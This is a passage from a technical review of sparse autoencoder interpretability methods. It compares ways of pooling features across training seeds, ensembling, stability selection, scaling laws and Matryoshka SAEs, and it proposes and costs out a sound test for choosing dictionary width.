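Assigning each sample to its strongest pattern discards its other patterns. That may be acceptable with three patterns, but a token with 64 active features would lose 63 of them. The method also produces only a combined grouping of the samples, not a combined set of patterns.

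Other methods cluster the components themselves. Icasso does this for independent component analysis, which describes data as a mixture of statistically independent signals. It runs the analysis many times and groups the components from all runs by the absolute correlation between them. A group is reliable if its members resemble one another much more than they resemble components in other groups. Icasso represents each group by its most central member, and the user can discard unreliable groups. The user also sets the number of groups, usually to the number of components in one run.

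Consensus matrix factorisation, which biologists use on single-cell measurements, follows a similar plan. It pools the gene patterns from many runs with the same K and discards any that are far from their nearest neighbours, since a pattern that other runs don't reproduce is probably an accident of one run. It then sorts the rest into K groups with k-means, takes the median of each group as the consensus pattern, and recalculates how strongly each consensus pattern appears in each cell. To choose K, the analyst repeats the procedure for a range of values and weighs how tight the groups are against the reconstruction error.

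### Pooling the features of several SAEs

Gerasimov and colleagues apply this approach to SAEs with 16,384 features trained on GPT-2. Their method has five steps:

1. Train several SAEs that differ only in seed.
2. Go through all their features in order, and add a feature to the pool only if its cosine with every feature already there is below 0.7.
3. Estimate the reappearance probability of each pooled feature from the same runs.
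4. Select the 16,384 features with the highest probabilities.
5. Use them as the starting directions of a new SAE, and tune it on about 2 million tokens. An ordinary run uses 1 billion.

The second step replaces clustering. It takes less computation and doesn't require choosing a number of groups, but the result depends on the order of the features. Take three directions in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.77, and the outer two have a cosine of 0.17. If the direction at 0 degrees comes first, the pool keeps it and the one at 80, but if the direction at 40 degrees comes first, the pool keeps only that one. The pool also stores the first version of each feature, whereas consensus factorisation takes a median to average out the differences between runs.

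A modest number of source runs provided enough stable features to fill most of the new dictionary. After tuning, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the features with the lowest probabilities. After the same tuning, this second dictionary reconstructed worse than an SAE that started from random weights.

They then compared the pooled dictionary with a standard TopK SAE on four SAEBench tests, in which higher scores are better:

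| Test | Standard SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The gain in interpretability is unsurprising, because stable features tend to have better explanations. Results were slightly worse on both tests that remove features. Without margins of error, some of these differences could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that pooling makes a dictionary much more useful for these tasks.

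Tuning also brought some of the instability back. In one example, all the selected features had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before tuning, but some fell below that afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as evidence that less stable directions help with reconstruction. A researcher could prevent this by fixing the directions and training only the encoder, though reconstruction would probably be worse.

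The minimum of 0.3 also shows that there were too few highly stable features to fill the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues had set the width in advance, so they had to include less stable features to reach it.

They measured how often the pooled features appear in single runs. A stricter test of the whole method would be to pool two separate sets of runs and compare the resulting dictionaries.

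### Ensembles that keep every feature

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines SAEs without selecting features. Its first method, naive bagging, trains SAEs with different seeds and averages their reconstructions. This is equivalent to joining the dictionaries end to end and dividing every activation by the number of SAEs. If eight SAEs all have the same feature, with an activation of 4 in each, the joint dictionary contains eight copies of it, each with an activation of 0.5.

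The second method, boosting, trains the SAEs one after another and does not measure agreement between runs. The first SAE reconstructs the activations, the second reconstructs the error left by the first, and so on, and the ensemble sums their reconstructions. Later SAEs therefore learn features that earlier ones missed, and these tend to be more specific.

Gadgil and colleagues compared ensembles of eight SAEs with one expanded SAE that had as many features as the whole ensemble. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best match in any of four repetitions of the same procedure.

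| Model | Measure | Expanded SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Stability | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| | Explained variance | 94.6% | 89.5% | 96.1% |
| Pythia-160M | Stability | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| | Explained variance | 98.7% | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Stability | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |
| | Explained variance | 94.8% | 97.4% | 99.5% |

They conclude that a larger SAE can have unreliable features and that boosting is a strong alternative to a larger dictionary. Boosting did reconstruct better than the expanded SAE in all three models, but the stability comparison is biased towards the ensembles. Four repetitions of bagging contain 32 SAEs, so each feature has 32 chances to be matched, while a feature of the expanded SAE has four. A feature that reappears in 5% of runs would be matched 81% of the time with 32 chances and 19% with four. Bagging can therefore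 score much higher even if its features are no more reproducible than those of the expanded SAE.

The expanded SAE also had to match the sparsity of the whole ensemble, so its L0 was presumably several times that of each member. High values of k can make seed stability collapse, as they did on Pythia-70M. This may explain why the expanded SAE on Pythia-160M scored only 0.204, compared with about 0.17 for random directions. Testing an expanded SAE with a lower L0 would show how much of the gap comes from width.

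Keeping every feature has a practical drawback. In the test that removes the 20 features most closely tied to gender, bagging did worse than the expanded SAE on all four pairs of professions, and boosting did better. For professors and nurses, the scores were 0.021 for bagging, 0.047 for the expanded SAE and 0.066 for boosting. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging leaves more than 20 similar gender features in the dictionary, so some remain after the test removes 20. Discarding near-duplicates, as Gerasimov and colleagues do, should help.

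### Does a pool have a natural size?

If every run drew on the same limited set of features, the pool of features from all runs would eventually stop growing, and its final size would be a natural choice of dictionary width. The nine Pythia-160M runs of Paulo and Belrose show little sign of such levelling off. The share of features that appear in only one run fell from 58% with two runs to about 35% with all nine.

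Each SAE had 32,768 features, so the ninth run added about 11,500 that none of the first eight contained. If each run after the first added at least that many, the pool would hold at least about 125,000 features after nine runs, nearly four times as many as a single dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose found that a power law fits the decline much better if the curve levels off above zero. Taken literally, this means every new run would add new features indefinitely. Nine runs are too few to establish that, and some features that appeared once are probably just uncommon. A feature with a 10% chance of appearing in any given run has a 43% chance of being absent from all eight other runs. Still, nine runs came nowhere near finding all the features, so the size of an unfiltered pool depends mostly on how many SAEs someone has trained.

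A researcher could instead keep every feature whose reappearance probability is above some threshold, without fixing the dictionary's size in advance. The exact threshold may not matter much near the top of the range. In one GPT-2 SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues found 6,547 features that had good explanations and a reappearance probability of at least 0.95. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 adds 1,053, or 16%.

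At such high thresholds, however, pooling adds hardly any features. A feature that appears in at least 95% of runs is almost certainly in the first run the researcher looks at, so the other runs mainly show which of that run's features are stable. Pooling adds more features at low thresholds, because a single run contains only about 30% of the features with a reappearance probability of 0.3.

Using the threshold still requires choosing a width for the source SAEs. In layer 7 of GPT-2, making them four times as wide gives almost four times as many features above the 0.95 threshold.

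### Setting the threshold by an error rate

Statisticians have a principled way to set such a threshold in regression, where the task is to find which of p candidate variables affect an outcome. The method, called stability selection, repeatedly draws a random half of the data and runs a selection procedure that picks q variables on average. It keeps the variables that appear in at least a share π of the runs, with π above one half. Under certain assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant variables among them is at most

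q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

With 1,000 candidates, 50 picked per run and a threshold of 0.9, this is about 3. With a threshold of 0.6, it is 12.5.

The bound comes from comparing two halves of the data that share no observations. If the procedure picks all irrelevant variables equally often and does no worse than guessing, it picks a given irrelevant variable from one half with probability at most q/p, and from both halves with probability at most (q/p)². A variable picked in a share π of all runs must be picked from both halves in at least a share 2π − 1 of the pairs. The chance that an irrelevant variable reaches that share is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1), and summing over at most p irrelevant variables gives the bound.

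A threshold on reappearance probability has no such guarantee. SAEs learn directions from a continuous space instead of choosing from a fixed list, so there is no obvious value for p. The runs that Gerasimov and colleagues pooled were also all trained on the same data, so a peculiarity of those texts could produce the same feature in every run. Training each pair of SAEs on separate halves of the data, with different seeds, would remove this second problem.

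The assumption about irrelevant variables is harder to satisfy. It requires errors to be spread evenly over the candidates, but absorbed and blended features can reappear in every run and so pass any threshold.

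## How is width chosen in practice, and what would a sound test require?

Most developers of public SAEs choose widths by convention and compute budget. The usual widths are powers of two or a fixed multiple of the activation vector's length, and developers explain their choices by how the SAEs will be used and how much computing they require. None of the developers whose recent releases are described here chose widths by measuring whether the features were reproducible.

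### The latest public releases

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. Every layer has SAEs with 16K and 256K features, and four layers of each model also have SAEs with 64K and about a million features. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests 256K features and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people. For tracing how features in one layer affect those in later layers, it says that wider dictionaries give a richer analysis but require so much more computation that 16K may be the better choice. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a guide to the SAEs for one of the models, recommends 64K or 256K.

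This advice may well be sensible, but a user can't easily check it. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. In the four layers with the wider choice, their release includes extra seeds for only one combination of width and L0, so a user can measure seed stability at that setting but not how it changes with width.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. Its standard width is 16 times the length of the activation vector, which gives 32K, 64K or 80K features depending on the model. For two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, it adds dictionaries 64 times that length to capture finer detail. In these two models the 32K dictionaries have an L0 of 50 and the 128K ones an L0 of 100, so a user who finds a difference between them can't tell whether width or L0 caused it.

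*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers 16K and 65K features for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3. These widths are close to those of the earlier suites in its comparison table.

Later projects often inherit these choices of width. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) took SAEs from three public suites and continued training them on models that also process images. Their method compares each feature before and after this training, so the dictionaries had to keep their original widths.

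Some projects do compare settings. *Sparse Readout Prism* compared them on reconstruction, how often the model's top prediction stayed the same, and how many features were dead or rarely active. A dictionary could do well on all three and still have features that training with another seed would not reproduce.

### What a scaling law optimises

Gao and colleagues introduced the best-known systematic approach to choosing width in 2024. They adapted it from language-model training, where researchers fit a curve to the results of small runs and use it to plan large ones. In one version, they looked for the lowest reconstruction error achievable with a given amount of compute, whether or not training had converged. They called this "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because people train an SAE to get its features and have little use for the reconstructions.

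In the other version, they trained each SAE until its error stopped improving. For n features of which k are active, the fitted error of the GPT-4 SAEs was

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term is the floor that no width can get below. Because of the product ln k · ln n, extra width helps more when more features are active. Doubling the width removes about 14% of the error above the floor at k = 128, compared with 11% at k = 32.

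A researcher can use a formula like this to estimate the error of a planned SAE, or how much computing is needed to reach a target error. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error at a fixed k. This is a reason to increase width with model size, but not a reason to choose any particular multiple, such as 16.

A width chosen to fit a compute budget can't show how many features the language model has. For GPT-2 small, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.6, where n is the dictionary width. If the compute per token is proportional to width, the compute for a full run grows as n^1.6, so ten times as much compute can train a dictionary about 4.2 times as wide. Cheaper computing would therefore raise the recommended width even though the language model hadn't changed.

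The formula also doesn't depend on which features the SAE learns, so two SAEs with the same width, k and error count as equally good even if their dictionaries are completely different. Gao and colleagues added four tests of quality: the effect on the model's predictions, the recovery of 61 labelled concepts, how well simple explanations fit the features, and whether removing a feature affects only a few outputs. Scores generally improved with width, but none of the tests measures whether a feature would reappear if the SAE were trained with another seed.

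### Sorting reasoning steps into categories

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) have come closest to choosing an SAE's width the way one chooses a number of clusters. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they wanted a short list of the kinds of intermediate step that reasoning models write out before they answer, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They trained TopK SAEs with only 5 to 50 features, in steps of five, and treated each feature as a category.

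They collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning and averaged the activations over each sentence. They set k to 3, assuming that each sentence fits one to three categories. With ten sizes and six layers, they had 60 combinations to compare for each of nine models.

A language model named and described each category after reading example sentences. Another language model then graded the list in three ways:

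- Consistency measures how accurately the grader can use the descriptions to tell which sentences belong to a category.
- Completeness measures how well sentences fit the categories assigned to them.
- Independence is the share of category pairs that the grader considers clearly different.

The average of the three scores rose with the number of categories. Venhoff and colleagues saw an elbow at 10 to 20 categories, but it came earlier for some models, so the final lists have between 5 and 15 categories.

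This is the elbow heuristic again, applied to a score for meaning instead of squared error. Such a score is closer to what the researchers wanted, but deciding where a rising curve bends is still partly a matter of judgement. They also rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, which can make small differences look large. Agreement between the graders and human annotators was moderate overall, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and much better for clearly defined categories. When a person labelled one model's 15 categories without seeing the automatic labels, eight matched fully and six partly.

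Venhoff and colleagues then tested the seed stability of a 15-feature SAE for one model and layer. They trained the SAE with five seeds and matched the features one to one in all ten pairs of runs. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) had a match with a cosine above 0.7. The share ranged from 80% to 100%, and the mean cosine was 0.886.

This is far above the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found in a dictionary of 131,000 features, but it doesn't show that 15 is the right number. The test was run only at that size, so 10 or 20 might have done as well. A dictionary that is too small can also be stable, just as k-means reliably merged the same two groups in the example with K = 2.

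The match rate also needs a baseline. Venhoff and colleagues first tried to measure independence by the cosines between features of the same dictionary, but abandoned this because the cosines were near 1 in all their configurations. If that is also true of the SAE in the seed test, a feature could match almost any feature from another run at the 0.7 threshold. Calculating the cosines between deliberately mismatched features would show whether this happened and require no further training.

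There is better evidence that the categories are useful. For each one, the researchers learned a direction that pushes a base model, which has had no reasoning training, towards that kind of step. For four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, this steering closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the base and reasoning models on mathematics problems. For two of them, choosing the category at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The researchers could have repeated this experiment with 5, 10, 15 and 20 categories and used the results to choose the number.

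### Training several sizes at once

A Matryoshka SAE avoids part of the choice by nesting small dictionaries inside a large one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced it because training SAEs of many sizes and testing each, the usual recommendation, is expensive. The loss adds up the errors of all the nested dictionaries:

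loss = Σ ‖x − (reconstruction from the first m features)‖², summed over the chosen sizes m

For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features help reconstruct the input at all five sizes, and the last 34,816 only at the largest.

The earlier example of feature absorption shows why this helps. The activation vector on "short" is s + t, where s stands for "starts with S" and t for the word itself. Suppose the nested sizes are 1 and 2, and the "starts with S" feature comes first. If the second feature absorbs it, the first is inactive on "short", and the inner dictionary has a squared error of 2. If the first feature stays active, the error is 1. The full dictionary reconstructs "short" perfectly either way, so the inner dictionary's higher error discourages absorption.

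On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, and needed only one feature per first letter where the BatchTopK SAE needed three. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

Nesting can introduce errors of its own. In the example, the first feature can lower the inner error by leaning slightly towards t, because it then captures more of "short". If the lean is small, this gain is larger than the loss on other words. A very small inner dictionary may therefore learn blends, as Chanin and colleagues found for SAEs that are too narrow. The inner sizes affect which blends it learns.

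With a Matryoshka SAE, someone still has to choose the inner dictionary sizes, the full width and L0. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the inner sizes at random for each batch, but fixed sizes did slightly better on Gemma. A later release, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, uses smaller inner dictionaries and larger steps between them to make the most frequent features easier to study. Gemma Scope 2 trains its SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka loss and still offers up to four widths.

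A Matryoshka SAE makes the choice of width less risky, because a wide dictionary keeps more of its broad features, but another seed might not learn the same features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the view that nesting leaves some known problems unsolved, and looks for ways to reduce redundancy and make feature meanings more stable.

### A test that follows from the evidence

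No published study seems to have used a cluster-number criterion as the full procedure for setting the width of an SAE of ordinary size. This is based on only one literature search, which returned nine papers, and a wider search might find an example. The nearest cases are the elbow for reasoning categories and the use of description length on images of digits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting seed stability, dead features and duplicates, but its recommendations don't include a rule for choosing width.

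A sound test would combine methods that researchers have so far used separately:

1. Decide what the features are for, choose a task that measures this, and set aside data for it.
2. Train SAEs at every combination of several widths and several values of L0.
3. Continue training until both the error and the agreement between runs level off.
4. Repeat each combination with different seeds and on more than one sample of text.
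5. Match the features between runs and correct the scores for chance.
6. Report the share and the number of stable features, without counting dead features or duplicates.
7. Check how many of the stable features have a match in the wider dictionaries.
8. Compare the remaining candidates on the task chosen at the start.

The researcher has to choose the dictionary's purpose before comparing widths, because the best width differs between tasks. A researcher who picks the task after seeing the results can make almost any width look best.

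The runs must also differ in the way the test assumes. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the high stability of archetypal SAEs to their initialization and how researchers measure stability. If every run builds its directions from the same data points and uses the standard starting weights, all the dictionaries are identical before training begins, whatever the seed. Measuring how well the dictionaries agree at the start of training would reveal this.

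The correction for chance should suit each setting. When stability collapsed at k = 256 on Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues considered whether their fixed threshold of 0.7 had caused the collapse. Features of the same dictionary become less similar as k rises, so they set a separate threshold for each k, at the 95th percentile of the best similarities that features reach with randomly chosen others. This threshold is higher if all the features point in similar directions, as they may in the reasoning SAEs.

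For the final comparison, *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests checking whether removing a feature removes the concept, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether its effects are limited to that concept. These checks matter because absorbed and blended features can pass every stability test.

A reasonable rule would then be to keep the narrowest dictionary whose task score is within seed-to-seed variation of the best score. The researcher should measure the chosen dictionary's score again on fresh data, because the best score among many settings is usually partly due to luck.

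### What the test would cost

Four widths, three values of L0 and five seeds make 60 training runs. Suppose the widths are 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K, and that the narrowest SAE needs a billion tokens. If the number of tokens grows as n^0.6, as it did for GPT-2 small, the costs are as follows, with one run at 16K as the unit:

| Width | Tokens per run | Cost of one run | Cost of 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
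| 16K | 1.0 billion | 1 | 15 |
| 32K | 1.5 billion | 3.0 | 45 |
| 64K | 2.3 billion | 9.2 | 138 |
| 128K | 3.5 billion | 27.9 | 418 |

The total is about 616 units, and the widest dictionary accounts for two-thirds of it. With the widths used in Gemma Scope 2, which increase fourfold at each step from 16K to a million features, the total would be about 13,000 units. These figures exclude the compute needed to run the language model and produce the activations, which SAEs trained on the same text can share.

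They may also be too low, because Gao and colleagues measured when the error converged, and agreement between seeds can keep rising long after that. At 3.5 billion tokens, each feature of the 128K dictionary gets less than half as much data as each feature of the 16K dictionary. Giving every feature the same amount would raise the total to 1,275 units.

Using separate samples of text need not add any runs. At each setting, three of the five seeds could use one sample and two could use another. Four of the ten pairs of runs would then differ only in seed, and six would differ in both seed and text. If the six pairs agreed much less than the four, the choice of text would matter. Five runs are enough to compare averages between settings, but not to certify individual features.

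The easiest way to reduce compute is to train the widest dictionary with two seeds instead of five, which leaves 51 runs and lowers the total to about 366 units. The widest dictionary can't pass the persistence test because there is no wider one to compare it with, so it serves mainly as a reference for the others.

A two-stage test saves more. The researcher trains two seeds at all 12 settings, then keeps the most promising L0 at each width and trains three more seeds for each of the three narrower dictionaries. That takes 33 runs and about 286 units, less than half of the original total. The final stability scores should come from the three new seeds alone, because the first two were used to select the settings.

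Looking up each feature's best match, instead of matching features one to one, further reduces compute at larger widths. Classifiers that predict stability from one run could help decide which settings to run with more seeds.

Testing each width at only one value of L0 would cut the number of runs by two-thirds, but a poor result could then be due to a badly chosen L0 rather than a bad width. Shorter training would hurt the wide dictionaries most.

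Developers of public SAEs are in the best position to run such a test, since they have already trained one SAE at most of the settings. Outsiders can't easily add seeds to Gemma Scope 2 or *Qwen-Scope*, because both used private training text. A second seed at every width, even for one layer and one L0, would let users measure how stability changes with width in the dictionaries they use.
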